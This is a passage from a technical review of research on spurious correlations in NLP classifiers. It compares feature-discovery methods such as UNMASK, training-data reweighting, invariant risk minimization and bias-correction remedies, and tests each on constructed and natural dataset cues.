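A simpler explanation is that the edits had to keep the label. GPT-4o had to remove "terrible" and leave the review just as negative, so a model that uses the rest of the review should make the same prediction. IMDB reviews average 231 tokens, and most presumably contain plenty of other criticism. The null result shows that BERT can make the same prediction without a particular word when the rest of the text expresses the same opinion, but not that it ignores the word when it is present.

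The screen even suggests the opposite. The eight IMDB features had passed it, so BERT was more likely to misjudge a positive review that contained words from a negative list, or a negative review with positive words. This looks a lot like the shortcut that Gardner and colleagues had in mind with "amazing". Investigating it would require editing the reviews that BERT got wrong, whereas UNMASK edits texts in which the cue and the label agree.

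### Toxic comments and preferred answers

CivilComments is a collection of online comments that annotators have labeled as toxic or not. All ten features that UNMASK selected from it passed on both models, with much larger effects than in MultiNLI:

| Feature | Change for BERT | Change for RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|
| Derogatory words ("idiot", "stupid") | −66.8 | −65.6 |
| Ethnic, religious or racial group names | −52.1 | −51.0 |
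| Racism or supremacy terms | −49.5 | −49.2 |
| Sexual orientation terms | −49.4 | −47.6 |
| Racial or ethnic identifiers | −48.5 | −47.8 |
| Social issues (racism, sexism) | −48.3 | −48.4 |
| Mentions of race or ethnicity | −46.3 | −45.2 |
| Religious keywords | −43.0 | −42.6 |
| Frequent use of "you" | −39.7 | −40.1 |
| Interjections | −24.3 | −28.4 |

Label errors can't explain drops of this size, since 49 of the 50 edits the reviewer checked were still correctly labeled. But the edits again removed several features at once. In a stricter version, GPT-4o removed one feature and kept the others. Nine features still passed on BERT, and interjections narrowly failed (*p* = 0.068).

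The group names are plausible shortcuts, because a comment isn't toxic just for mentioning Muslims. Without access to CivilComments' identity annotations, UNMASK found terms for six of the eight annotated identities, missing "male" and "female". By comparison, the ten single words most strongly associated with toxicity were all insults.

Calling someone an idiot is a large part of what makes a comment toxic, so the feature "idiot" has the same relation to its label as "terrible" has to a bad review. Ravuru and Srivastava's reasoning about sentiment implies that it should have had no effect, but it had the largest effect of all. Perhaps short comments contain little other evidence for a model to use once the insult is removed, or perhaps the other features removed with it mattered more. Either way, UNMASK evidently doesn't separate genuine features from spurious ones, so a person still has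 to.

The same problem comes up in RewardBench2, which tests reward models, the models that score answers when developers train a chatbot. Each item has a prompt, a preferred answer and a rejected one. Ravuru and Srivastava ran only the discovery stages here and did not test any model, so the results are about the benchmark alone:

| Subset | Feature | Goes with | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | Request for personal information, refusal phrase in the answer | Preferred | 161 |
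| Safety | "Sorry" or "apologies" | Preferred | 25.5 |
| Math | "Let me help you solve this step by step" | Preferred | 22.7 |
| Focus | Over 300 words | Rejected | 6.39 |
| Ties | Names of Harry Potter houses | Preferred | 3.60 |

Refusing to give out personal information is often the right answer, so an odds ratio of 161 isn't necessarily a flaw. The Harry Potter houses may be correct answers to a question about them. The opening phrase in the math subset is more likely to be a spurious cue, since it doesn't affect whether the solution is right. In a sixth subset, on following precise instructions, none of 95 candidate features predicted the preferred answer.

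UNMASK can only find features that can be written as a line of code. It could find an "@", a list of female words or a long text, but not Shakespeare's style or the embedding clusters that Ludan and colleagues used. Ravuru and Srivastava list topic and style among the shortcuts it can't detect.

### Removing the correlation from the training data

An alternative to editing test examples is to remove the correlations from the training data, retrain the model and check whether it still behaves as if they were there. *Stubborn Lexical Bias in Data and Models* (Serrano, Dodge and Smith, 2023) did this for thousands of words at once.

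To test whether a model relies on a word, researchers can split the test examples that contain it by label. In SNLI's training data, "nobody" appears in 2,368 contradictions and only 13 pairs with other labels, so test pairs containing "nobody" are usual if they are contradictions and unusual otherwise. A model that has learned to associate the word with contradiction should do better on the usual examples than on the unusual ones.

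A permutation test then gives the probability that a gap at least this large would arise if the model's correct answers were spread at random. Suppose the model gets all eight usual examples right but only one of the four unusual ones. There are 220 ways to choose which nine of the twelve are correct, and four of them include all the usual examples, so *p* = 4/220 ≈ 0.018. Serrano and colleagues ran a single test per model, pooling the examples for the 50 words that Gardner and colleagues' *z*-statistic ranked as most strongly associated with each label.

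They then gave each training example a weight, which determines how much it counts during training, and adjusted the weights to divide each word's total weight as evenly as possible among the labels. In SNLI, they balanced 3,866 words this way. The two question datasets below are QNLI, where a model judges whether a sentence answers a question, and QQP, where it judges whether two questions are duplicates. The imbalance is the average distance between a label's share of a word's weight and an equal share. For RoBERTa, the table gives the largest *p*-value from three runs.

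| | SNLI | QNLI | QQP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word imbalance, original | 0.057 | 0.042 | 0.154 |
| Word imbalance, reweighted | 0.040 | 0.012 | 0.047 |
| RoBERTa *p*-value, original | 2 × 10⁻²³ | 0.053 | 2 × 10⁻¹⁷ |
| RoBERTa *p*-value, reweighted | 3 × 10⁻¹⁴ | 0.76 | 1 × 10⁻⁵ |
| LSTM *p*-value, original | 6 × 10⁻⁸³ | 3 × 10⁻⁶¹ | 10⁻⁶³⁸ |
| LSTM *p*-value, reweighted | 2 × 10⁻⁷⁵ | 2 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 10⁻⁷⁶² |

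(In MultiNLI, the imbalance was only 0.022 to begin with, and reweighting raised it to 0.084, so they left that dataset out.)

After reweighting, RoBERTa still did better on the usual examples in SNLI and QQP. The LSTMs showed the same gap without any earlier training on general text, so RoBERTa's earlier training may not be the cause. For the LSTM on QQP, the evidence of a gap became stronger, although the paper describes a general rise in *p*-values.

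These *p*-values show that a gap exists but don't measure its size. Serrano and colleagues don't report the two accuracies, so we can't tell how much of the gap the reweighting removed. The gap could also have a cause other than the words. The unusual examples may be harder or more often mislabeled, as the paper suggests for "favorite". SNLI's captions seldom reveal what anyone's favorite thing is, so a hypothesis with that word is nearly always neutral, and the few exceptions may be mistakes. Even a model that ignored the word would do worse on those. Editing the words out, as UNMASK does, would help distinguish these explanations.

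Reweighting can't add variety either. To balance "nobody" alone, the 13 exceptions would need two-thirds of the total weight, so each would have to count about 364 times as much as a contradiction. A model could fit them by memorizing 13 sentences. The heavy weights also make anything else in those sentences a potential new cue. In a random sample of 200 word pairs per dataset, the average imbalance rose from 0.059 to 0.122 in SNLI, from 0.134 to 0.173 in QNLI and from 0.215 to 0.224 in QQP. This is consistent with Schwartz and Stanovsky's example, in which every single word is balanced but "very good" still predicts the label.

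Serrano and colleagues conclude that changing the training data may not be enough to remove such biases from models. Their results support this conclusion for this kind of reweighting. They are weaker evidence about collecting new examples with the unusual labels, because new examples would add variety that reweighting can't.

### Telling spurious words from genuine ones

In *Identifying Spurious Correlations for Robust Text Classification*, Wang and Culotta (2020) had already tried to automate the judgment that UNMASK leaves to people, by comparing sentences that differ mainly in one word. For example, "It's refreshing to see a movie that" comes from a positive review, while its closest match, which has "rare" instead of "refreshing", comes from a negative one. But "under the direction of Spielberg" and "under the direction of Kevin" both come from positive reviews. The label changes with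 the word only in the first pair, so "refreshing" looks genuine and "Spielberg" looks spurious.

With positive reviews as 1 and negative ones as −1, the average effect of a word *w* over the *N* sentences that contain it is

τ = (1/*N*) Σ (*y*ₛ − *y*ₛ*)

where *s** is the closest match for sentence *s*. The first pair contributes 2 and the second 0. Good matches are often unavailable, so Wang and Culotta fed this number and the quality of the matches into a classifier, which they trained on 200 to 300 hand-labeled words per dataset. Given a random spurious word and a random genuine one, it ranked the spurious one as more likely to be spurious 66% to 82% of the time, depending on the dataset. That is useful for making a shortlist but too unreliable to replace human judgment.

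They also checked that the likely spurious words mattered to a simple text classifier. With those words removed, the classifier did better on reviews where the words had pointed to the wrong label and worse on reviews where they had pointed to the right one.

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2021), in *Identifying and Mitigating Spurious Correlations for Improving Robustness in NLP Models*, started from the model. (These are different Wangs from the one above and the one behind ComVE.) They listed the words with the highest attention scores in BERT, meaning those that contribute most to the internal summary it uses for classification. They then favored words that were important in one dataset but not in another, such as "Spielberg", which matters only in film reviews, over words like "good", which matter in any review. Because this step also keeps genuine words that belong to one subject, such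 as "delicious", they finally swapped in synonyms and kept the words for which accuracy changed. When "loaf" replaced "bread" in a complaint about a bread container, BERT's answer went from negative to positive.

People then judged whether each of the top 50 words really determined the sentiment. The share they considered spurious was:

| Dataset | Attention only | After comparing datasets | After synonyms |
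|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 2% | 4% | 32% |
| Yelp | 18% | 30% | 56% |
| Amazon kitchen products | 78% | 100% | 100% |

This test replaces words with synonyms, which UNMASK's editor is not allowed to use. A model that understands "bread" should treat "loaf" much the same, so a changed answer suggests that the model has associated the label with a particular word. The answer could also change because the replacement makes the sentence awkward, as in "the hopes it would keep loaf I made fresh".

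These human judgments concern whether a word is spurious, not whether BERT uses it. To test the method against known answers, Wang and colleagues used an existing set of biographies of surgeons and physicians from which nine-tenths of the female surgeons and male physicians had been removed, so that words such as "she" and "Mr." predicted the profession. Of the twelve words on a list of gendered words, six were in the method's top ten and nine were in its top 50.

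Edits can also test for the opposite failure, in which a model fails to use the words that determine the label. *Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Text Classification via Automatically Generated Counterfactuals* (Wang and Culotta, 2020) uses edits that change the label, such as replacing "boring" with "interesting" in a book review. A model that uses those words should change its prediction. An ordinary classifier lost 10 to 37 points of accuracy on reviews that people had rewritten this way.

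### A source of candidates for constructed cues

UNMASK could also help researchers who construct dataset-specific cues, though this is only a suggestion. GPT-4o writes true-or-false tests that a program can run on every text, and filtering requires such a test.

The best candidates for a filtered cue would be among the features that UNMASK rejects. UNMASK selects features with strong original correlations, while a filtered cue is easiest to interpret if its original correlation is close to zero. It rejected 162 of the 172 features in the MultiNLI run, and some of those presumably occur often without predicting any label. Even rare features could work in a dataset this large.

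An experimenter could then train one model on the original data and others on sets with increasingly strong correlations, and test them all on the same edited examples. This would show how strong a correlation has to be before a model starts to use the feature. Comparing the models would also cancel out some of the label errors, since a mistaken edit affects every model.

The remaining tests could help check the skewed training set for unintended cues, since they include features the experimenter may not have thought of.

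## Whether remedies that work on constructed cues work on natural ones

A remedy that works on an inserted token may not work on an annotation artefact. The best evidence comes from researchers who tried the same remedy on both.

### Invariant risk minimization

Ordinary training, called empirical risk minimization (ERM), pools all the data and minimizes the average error. Invariant risk minimization (IRM) keeps the training data in two or more sets, called environments, and looks for a rule that is the best available in every one of them. If a cue predicts the label better in one environment than in another, no single way of using it is best in both.

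The practical version of IRM minimizes the sum, over the environments *e*, of

*R*ₑ + λ × (d*R*ₑ/d*w*)²

where *R*ₑ is the model's average error in environment *e*, and *w* is a number that multiplies all the model's scores. Training never changes *w*, which stays at 1. The derivative only measures whether the model would do better in that environment if it were slightly more or less confident. The experimenter chooses λ, the weight of the penalty.

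Suppose a token matches the label in 70% of examples in one environment and 90% in the other. A model that uses only the token minimizes its overall error by being 80% confident, which is too high for the first environment and too low for the second. With the usual error function, the derivatives are 0.14 and −0.14, and squaring them keeps them from cancelling. A feature that matches the label 75% of the time in both environments has no penalty. With a large enough λ, the model should rely on that feature instead of the token, even though the token matches the label more often on average.

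The standard demonstration uses pictures of handwritten digits whose color predicts the label in training but is misleading in the test. *Fairness and Robustness in Invariant Learning* (2020) reports test accuracies of 17% for empirical risk minimization (ERM) and 66.9% for invariant risk minimization (IRM).

Theoretical work has been less encouraging. *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* (2020) argues that we can often expect IRM to do no better than ERM. *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (Kamath, Tangella and colleagues, 2021) shows that the practical version of IRM can fail even on very simple problems and is very sensitive to which examples are sampled.

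### From single letters to real sentences

Dranker, He and Belinkov (2021), in *IRM—when it works and when it doesn't*, tested IRM on NLI in three increasingly natural settings.

The first setting was a toy version of the task in which the premise and hypothesis were single letters and the label was "entailment" if they matched. The researchers changed 25% of the training labels at random and added to each hypothesis a letter that agreed with the label 80% of the time in one environment and 90% in the other. The second setting used real SNLI pairs and put a token in front of each hypothesis that agreed with the label 70% or 90% of the time.

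In the third setting, the cues were artefacts that SNLI and MultiNLI already contain. Nobody can set the strength of an artefact directly, so Dranker and colleagues trained a model on the hypotheses alone and sorted the training pairs by whether its prediction was confident and right, confident and wrong, or not confident. They mixed the first two groups in ratios of 7 to 3 and 9 to 1 to create two environments with the same cue strengths as in the token experiment. They did the same for word overlap between the premise and hypothesis.

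The table gives results on test examples where the cue always points to the wrong label. The last row is an F1 score.

| Data | Cue | ERM | IRM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single letters | Added letter | 0.0% | 100.0% |
| SNLI | Added token | 79.2% | 83.5% |
| SNLI | Artefacts in the hypothesis | 62.6% | 65.1% |
| MultiNLI | Word overlap | 62.7 | 64.1 |

IRM solved the toy task completely but helped much less on real sentences. With the added token, it recovered a little under half of the accuracy that ERM lost relative to a model trained without tokens, which scored 88.9%. The gains on natural artefacts were smaller still, and the gain for word overlap was well within the variation between runs. IRM also lowered accuracy from 97.4% to 91.4% on SNLI pairs where the hypothesis artefacts pointed to the right label.

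IRM's benefit therefore fell most when the task changed from letters to sentences, while the cue was still artificial. Dranker and colleagues suggest this is because BERT can get about 90% of SNLI right from the sentences, whereas the token was right only 80% of the time, so ERM training did not strongly favor relying on the token. In the toy task, by contrast, the added letter was right 85% of the time and the matching rule only 75%.

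The two SNLI experiments differ in more than whether the cue is natural. Every pair had a token, but only about 82% had a usable hypothesis artefact and 52% a usable overlap cue. When the researchers varied this share, IRM did better as more examples had a cue, and with tokens it outperformed ERM only when most examples had one. On smaller training sets with natural cues, ERM usually did better, and some IRM runs fell to near-chance accuracy.

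The pairs on which artefacts mislead are probably also harder for other reasons. Annotators disagreed about them much more often, so even a model that ignored the artefacts would have scored lower on them. Tokens don't have this problem, because the experimenter assigns them at random.

Dranker and colleagues also tested the models on two challenge sets made by other researchers. IRM did no better than ERM on one and worse on the other, so any gains it made did not extend to examples constructed differently.

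### Three ways a shortcut can arise

A cue can come to predict a label for different reasons, and IRM might not handle them all equally well. Grunenwald, Crabbé and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Spurious Correlations*, distinguish three mechanisms:

- **Label-generated features:** the label causes the feature. The experimenters inserted a word such as "moon" or "sun" before function words like "the" and "of", and chose the word according to the label.
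- **Confounding:** something else influences both the label and the feature. Here, a hidden variable changed some of the labels and also determined which word was inserted.
- **Selection bias:** the label and the feature both affect whether an example gets into the dataset. The experimenters kept mostly helpful book reviews with high star ratings and unhelpful ones with low ratings, for instance.

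The first two mechanisms use inserted cues. The third uses filtering, and the username experiment is an extreme case of it. The study is therefore one of the few that test a remedy on both approaches.

The three tasks were judging whether Amazon book reviews are helpful, sorting AG News articles into four topics, and telling thrillers from romances by their plot descriptions. In the last two tasks, the filtered cue was text length. Both the inserted label words and the filtered cues agreed with the label in 70% of examples in one environment and 90% in the other. Grunenwald and colleagues trained only a final layer on top of DistilBERT. The table gives accuracy with ERM and then IRM when the cue was reversed.

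| Mechanism | Amazon | AG News | Film genres |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label-generated | 11.7% → 67.2% | 41.7% → 79.8% | 14.7% → 72.8% |
| Confounding | 50.1% → 63.8% | 24.4% → 69.9% | 62.2% → 69.1% |
| Selection bias | 54.4% → 72.1% | 75.6% → 83.6% | 20.9% → 70.1% |

IRM scored 6.9 to 58.1 points higher in all nine cases. On test data with the same correlations as the training data, it scored 2.2 to 11.7 points lower.

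These gains are far larger than those in SNLI, and mislabeled training examples may be a major reason. Grunenwald and colleagues deliberately made 20% of the training labels wrong in the label-generated experiments so that the text's content would not "trivially" dominate the cue. An appendix shows what happens at other noise levels:

| Task | Wrong labels | Inserted words: ERM → IRM | Filtered cue: ERM → IRM |
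|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 0% | 41.2% → 67.6% | 55.5% → 71.1% |
| Amazon | 20% | 11.2% → 67.2% | 30.2% → 70.5% |
| AG News | 0% | 80.7% → 73.3% | 75.4% → 83.1% |
| AG News | 20% | 41.0% → 80.2% | 42.2% → 79.7% |
| Film genres | 0% | 51.6% → 68.5% | 54.2% → 70.7% |
| Film genres | 20% | 14.9% → 73.3% | 20.0% → 67.7% |

IRM's effect ranged from a loss of 7 points to a gain of 26 when the labels were correct, and it gained between 37 and 58 points when a fifth of them were wrong. Label noise mattered more than whether the cue was inserted or filtered, and IRM's accuracy was fairly similar for both kinds of cue. This fits the SNLI results. IRM helps most when the cue predicts the training labels better than the content does, and an experimenter can create that condition with any kind of cue.

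The results for confounding are less certain. In the same appendix, ERM beats every version of IRM at every noise level, which contradicts both the main results and the accompanying statement that IRM always does better. The hidden variable also copied the true label in half of the examples, so it wasn't purely an outside influence.

Another problem is that Grunenwald and colleagues chose λ by comparing accuracy on a test set with reversed cues, which no one can build without knowing the cues.

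### Gender and actors' names

In the same study, Grunenwald and colleagues then tested more natural cues using Bias in Bios, a collection of short biographies in which some professions are mostly male and others mostly female. They paired a male-dominated profession with a female-dominated one and trained models to tell them apart. They call the correlation between gender and profession naturally occurring. Its direction is natural, but they set its strength by choosing biographies so that 99% of people in one environment and 80% in the other had the gender typical of their profession. They also made 25% of the training labels wrong.

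On test biographies of people with the less typical gender for their profession, IRM raised average accuracy over ten pairs of professions from 43.4% to 78.8%. The gain was larger for the five pairs of similar professions (28.3% to 72.3%) than for the five dissimilar pairs (58.4% to 85.3%). Biographies of dissimilar professions, such as rapper and nurse, differ in many ways, so the model relies less on pronouns to tell them apart. For attorneys and paralegals, the most similar pair, IRM reached only 47.1%, slightly worse than guessing.

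A single run with six professions suggests that gender is a weaker cue when there are more differences to learn from. In that run, ERM scored 70.6% on the reversed test, and only about a quarter of its answers followed the misleading gender.

IRM did less well with actors' names. Grunenwald and colleagues used a program by Eshuijs and colleagues to insert Morgan Freeman's name into positive film reviews and Adam Sandler's into negative ones. The names appeared in 5% of the reviews and matched the label 100% of the time in one environment and 85% in the other. Unlike "moon" and "sun", the names may already have had positive or negative associations in DistilBERT.

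| Test reviews | ERM | IRM, λ = 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Original names | 75.9% | 71.6% |
| Helpful actor | 87.0% | 72.6% |
| Misleading actor | 57.4% | 67.1% |

IRM was 9.7 points more accurate than ERM on reviews with a misleading actor but 4.3 points less accurate on the original reviews. Misleading actors would have to appear in about 31% of reviews before this version of IRM had the higher overall accuracy, even if no actor pointed to the right label. With a lighter penalty (λ = 10), IRM avoided the loss on the original reviews, and its average accuracy over the three versions of the reviews was slightly above ERM's. A misleading actor still lowered its accuracy by 14.6 points, compared with 18.6 for ERM.

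The strong penalty also didn't stop the names from affecting the model's predictions. In negative reviews, Freeman's name still lowered accuracy by 14.8 points. In positive reviews, Sandler's name now raised it by 5.1 points, a reversal of its earlier effect. Averaging the two gives a drop of only 4.9 points, which makes the model look more robust than it was.

A remedy that targets the names directly may have a better trade-off. Eshuijs and colleagues disabled the responsible attention heads in GPT-2, which removed most of the damage from misleading names with little loss in performance otherwise. The models and training data differ, though, so this comparison is indirect.

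### Correcting for what a biased model can predict

Another family of remedies starts with a model that sees only the suspect part of the input. He and colleagues train a biased model first, for example on hypotheses alone, and then train a main model so that the two together give the right answer:

*p*(label) ∝ *p*_biased(label) × *p*_main(label)

If the biased model is already almost certain of the right label, the product of the two models' probabilities favors that label whatever the main model predicts, so the main model learns almost nothing from that pair. If the biased model gives each of the three labels a probability of 1/3, the main model learns as it normally would. Only the main model is used at test time.

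The correction method of He et al. worked on both constructed and natural cues. They added a feature to SNLI that revealed the label in training but not in the test. Ordinary models became much less accurate once most training pairs had the feature, while the corrected models' accuracy stayed about the same. Correcting for natural artefacts also improved results on two challenge sets but somewhat reduced accuracy on the original tests.

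However, a biased model is harder to build for a natural cue. If the cue is a token, the biased model can be given only that token. For natural artefacts, one biased model was given the words of both sentences but not their order, and it classified 81.2% of SNLI examples correctly. He et al. acknowledge that such a model also captures some of the sentences' meaning, so correcting for it may make the main model less likely to learn things it should.

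Belinkov, Poliak and colleagues (2019), in *Don't Take the Premise for Granted*, found a much bigger difference between constructed and natural cues. They tried two methods. One trains the part of the model that reads the hypothesis so that a second classifier can't predict the label from that part's output. The other replaces some premises with random ones and penalizes the model for still predicting the original label.

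In a toy task like the one above, where an added "c" gave away the label, an ordinary model scored 50% on test examples without the "c", while both methods reached 100% with suitable settings. Belinkov and colleagues then trained on SNLI and tested on 12 other test sets. The first method beat ordinary training on nine, but the median change across all the sets was only about 1.2 points. On the hard SNLI examples, the most direct test of whether a model has stopped relying on SNLI's artefacts, it scored 1.75 points lower than ordinary training.

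The random-premise method improved results on only five test sets, though some of the gains look impressive. Comparing them with the most common labels that Poliak and colleagues reported makes them look less so:

| Test set | Ordinary training | Random premises | Always the most common label |
|---|---|---|---|
| ADD-1 | 66.2% | 83.5% | 85.3% |
| SICK | 25.6% | 56.8% | 56.9% |
| SPR | 52.5% | 65.4% | 65.4% |
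| FN+ | 50.9% | 57.0% | 57.5% |

In all four cases, the method scored almost exactly what a model would get by always giving the same answer. The model that did best on ADD-1 got only 34.6% of SNLI right, about chance, so it had probably stopped distinguishing the labels.

The best settings also differed. The toy task needed a very strong correction, while moderate settings were enough for real sentences. Settings tuned on an artificial cue would probably have been a poor choice for SNLI.

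The generative classifier, which judges labels by how well they predict the premise, is the clearest case of a remedy that looked better on a constructed cue. When *A Generative Approach for Mitigating Structural Biases in Natural Language Inference* added tokens to MultiNLI, the ordinary classifier was more accurate at first but fell below the generative one when the tokens were very reliable. With natural artefacts, the ordinary classifier stayed well ahead, even on hard examples that a hypothesis-only model gets wrong:

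| Classifier | SNLI, all | SNLI, hard | MultiNLI, all | MultiNLI, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 90.8% | 81.0% | 85.7% | 78.8% |
| Generative | 70.8% | 73.2% | 64.2% | 64.1% |
| Generative, then trained to classify | 86.3% | 82.2% | 79.7% | 76.5% |

The generative classifier was about as accurate on hard examples as on the full test set, as intended, but it was a poor classifier. It has to learn to predict every word of the premise, although most of them don't affect the label. People who explained SNLI's labels highlighted fewer than 21% of the premise's words on average.

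Training the generative classifier further to classify recovered most of the accuracy and brought back a little of the reliance on artefacts. It then slightly outperformed the ordinary classifier on hard SNLI examples. The generative classifier resisted natural cues in the hypothesis, as expected from the token experiment. But the token experiment was misleading about which classifier would be more accurate, because natural artefacts do less damage than a nearly perfect token.

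### Explanations

The effects of training on explanations can be compared only indirectly between constructed and natural cues. Ludan and colleagues tested it on cues they had induced and found that it usually helped, but not when the cues were usernames. Ross, Peters and Marasovic used released datasets with known artefacts and tested on examples where those artefacts mislead. They found that explanations could make models more robust when training data was scarce but tended to make them less robust when it was plentiful.

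These results may not conflict. Ludan and colleagues used at most 4,000 training examples, far fewer than SNLI contains. Their main cues also predicted the label perfectly, so a model that learned the intended task from the explanations had much more to gain. Both teams report that larger models benefit more, although Ludan and colleagues' figures only partly support this.

To find out whether the amount of data or the kind of cue explains the difference, someone would have to train the same model on both kinds of cue with several amounts of data.

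### Cues to ignore and cues to use

*Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?* (Joshi et al., 2022) draws a distinction that may explain some of these differences. Some features are irrelevant to the label, and a good model should ignore them. Others, such as "not", affect the label without determining it, so a good model has to use them together with the rest of the text. He et al. had earlier made a similar point, that the problem is a feature's relation to the label and not the feature itself.

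Inserted tokens and usernames are clearly irrelevant to the task, so a remedy can safely make a model ignore every "@". Negation is different, because a model that ignored "not" couldn't tell "The man is asleep" from "The man is not asleep". The remedy therefore has to remove only the model's habit of treating "not" as a sign of contradiction. Word overlap is similar to negation, because a model has to compare the words in the two sentences to do the task.

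Whether a model should ignore gender depends on the task. In Bias in Bios, "she" has no bearing on whether someone is a surgeon or a nurse, so a model should ignore it. In e-SNLI, the word "woman" in a caption doesn't favor any label, but a model needs it to judge the hypothesis that a man is sleeping. The female-word cue is therefore more like negation than usernames, even though filtering created the correlation.

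In principle, IRM can handle both groups because it penalizes unstable rules, not the use of a word. But learning to ignore a token is presumably easier than learning how "not" changes the meaning of a sentence. IRM helped more with tokens than with hypothesis artefacts, which fits this explanation, but the evidence is weak because the artefacts also appeared in fewer examples and the test pairs were harder.

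The number of cues may also matter. When the constructed cue is a single token, a model that stops using it has to use the content. SNLI's hypotheses contain many weak cues, including negation, length and words about sleeping, so a model that stops relying on "nobody" can still use "asleep". Methods that start from a hypothesis-only model have an advantage here because they cover all the cues that model has learned, including those researchers haven't identified.

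These remedies still require someone to suspect that the cue is in the hypothesis. Most of the other successes also depended on knowing where the cue was. Dranker and colleagues needed a biased model to create their environments, and Grunenwald and colleagues varied the strength of a cue they had chosen. Without that knowledge, one could use existing divisions in the data, such as genres or websites, and hope that the cue's strength differs between them. According to Grunenwald and colleagues, the 2021 benchmark WILDS tested IRM on such naturally occurring differences, including in language tasks, and found no consistent advantage over ordinary training.
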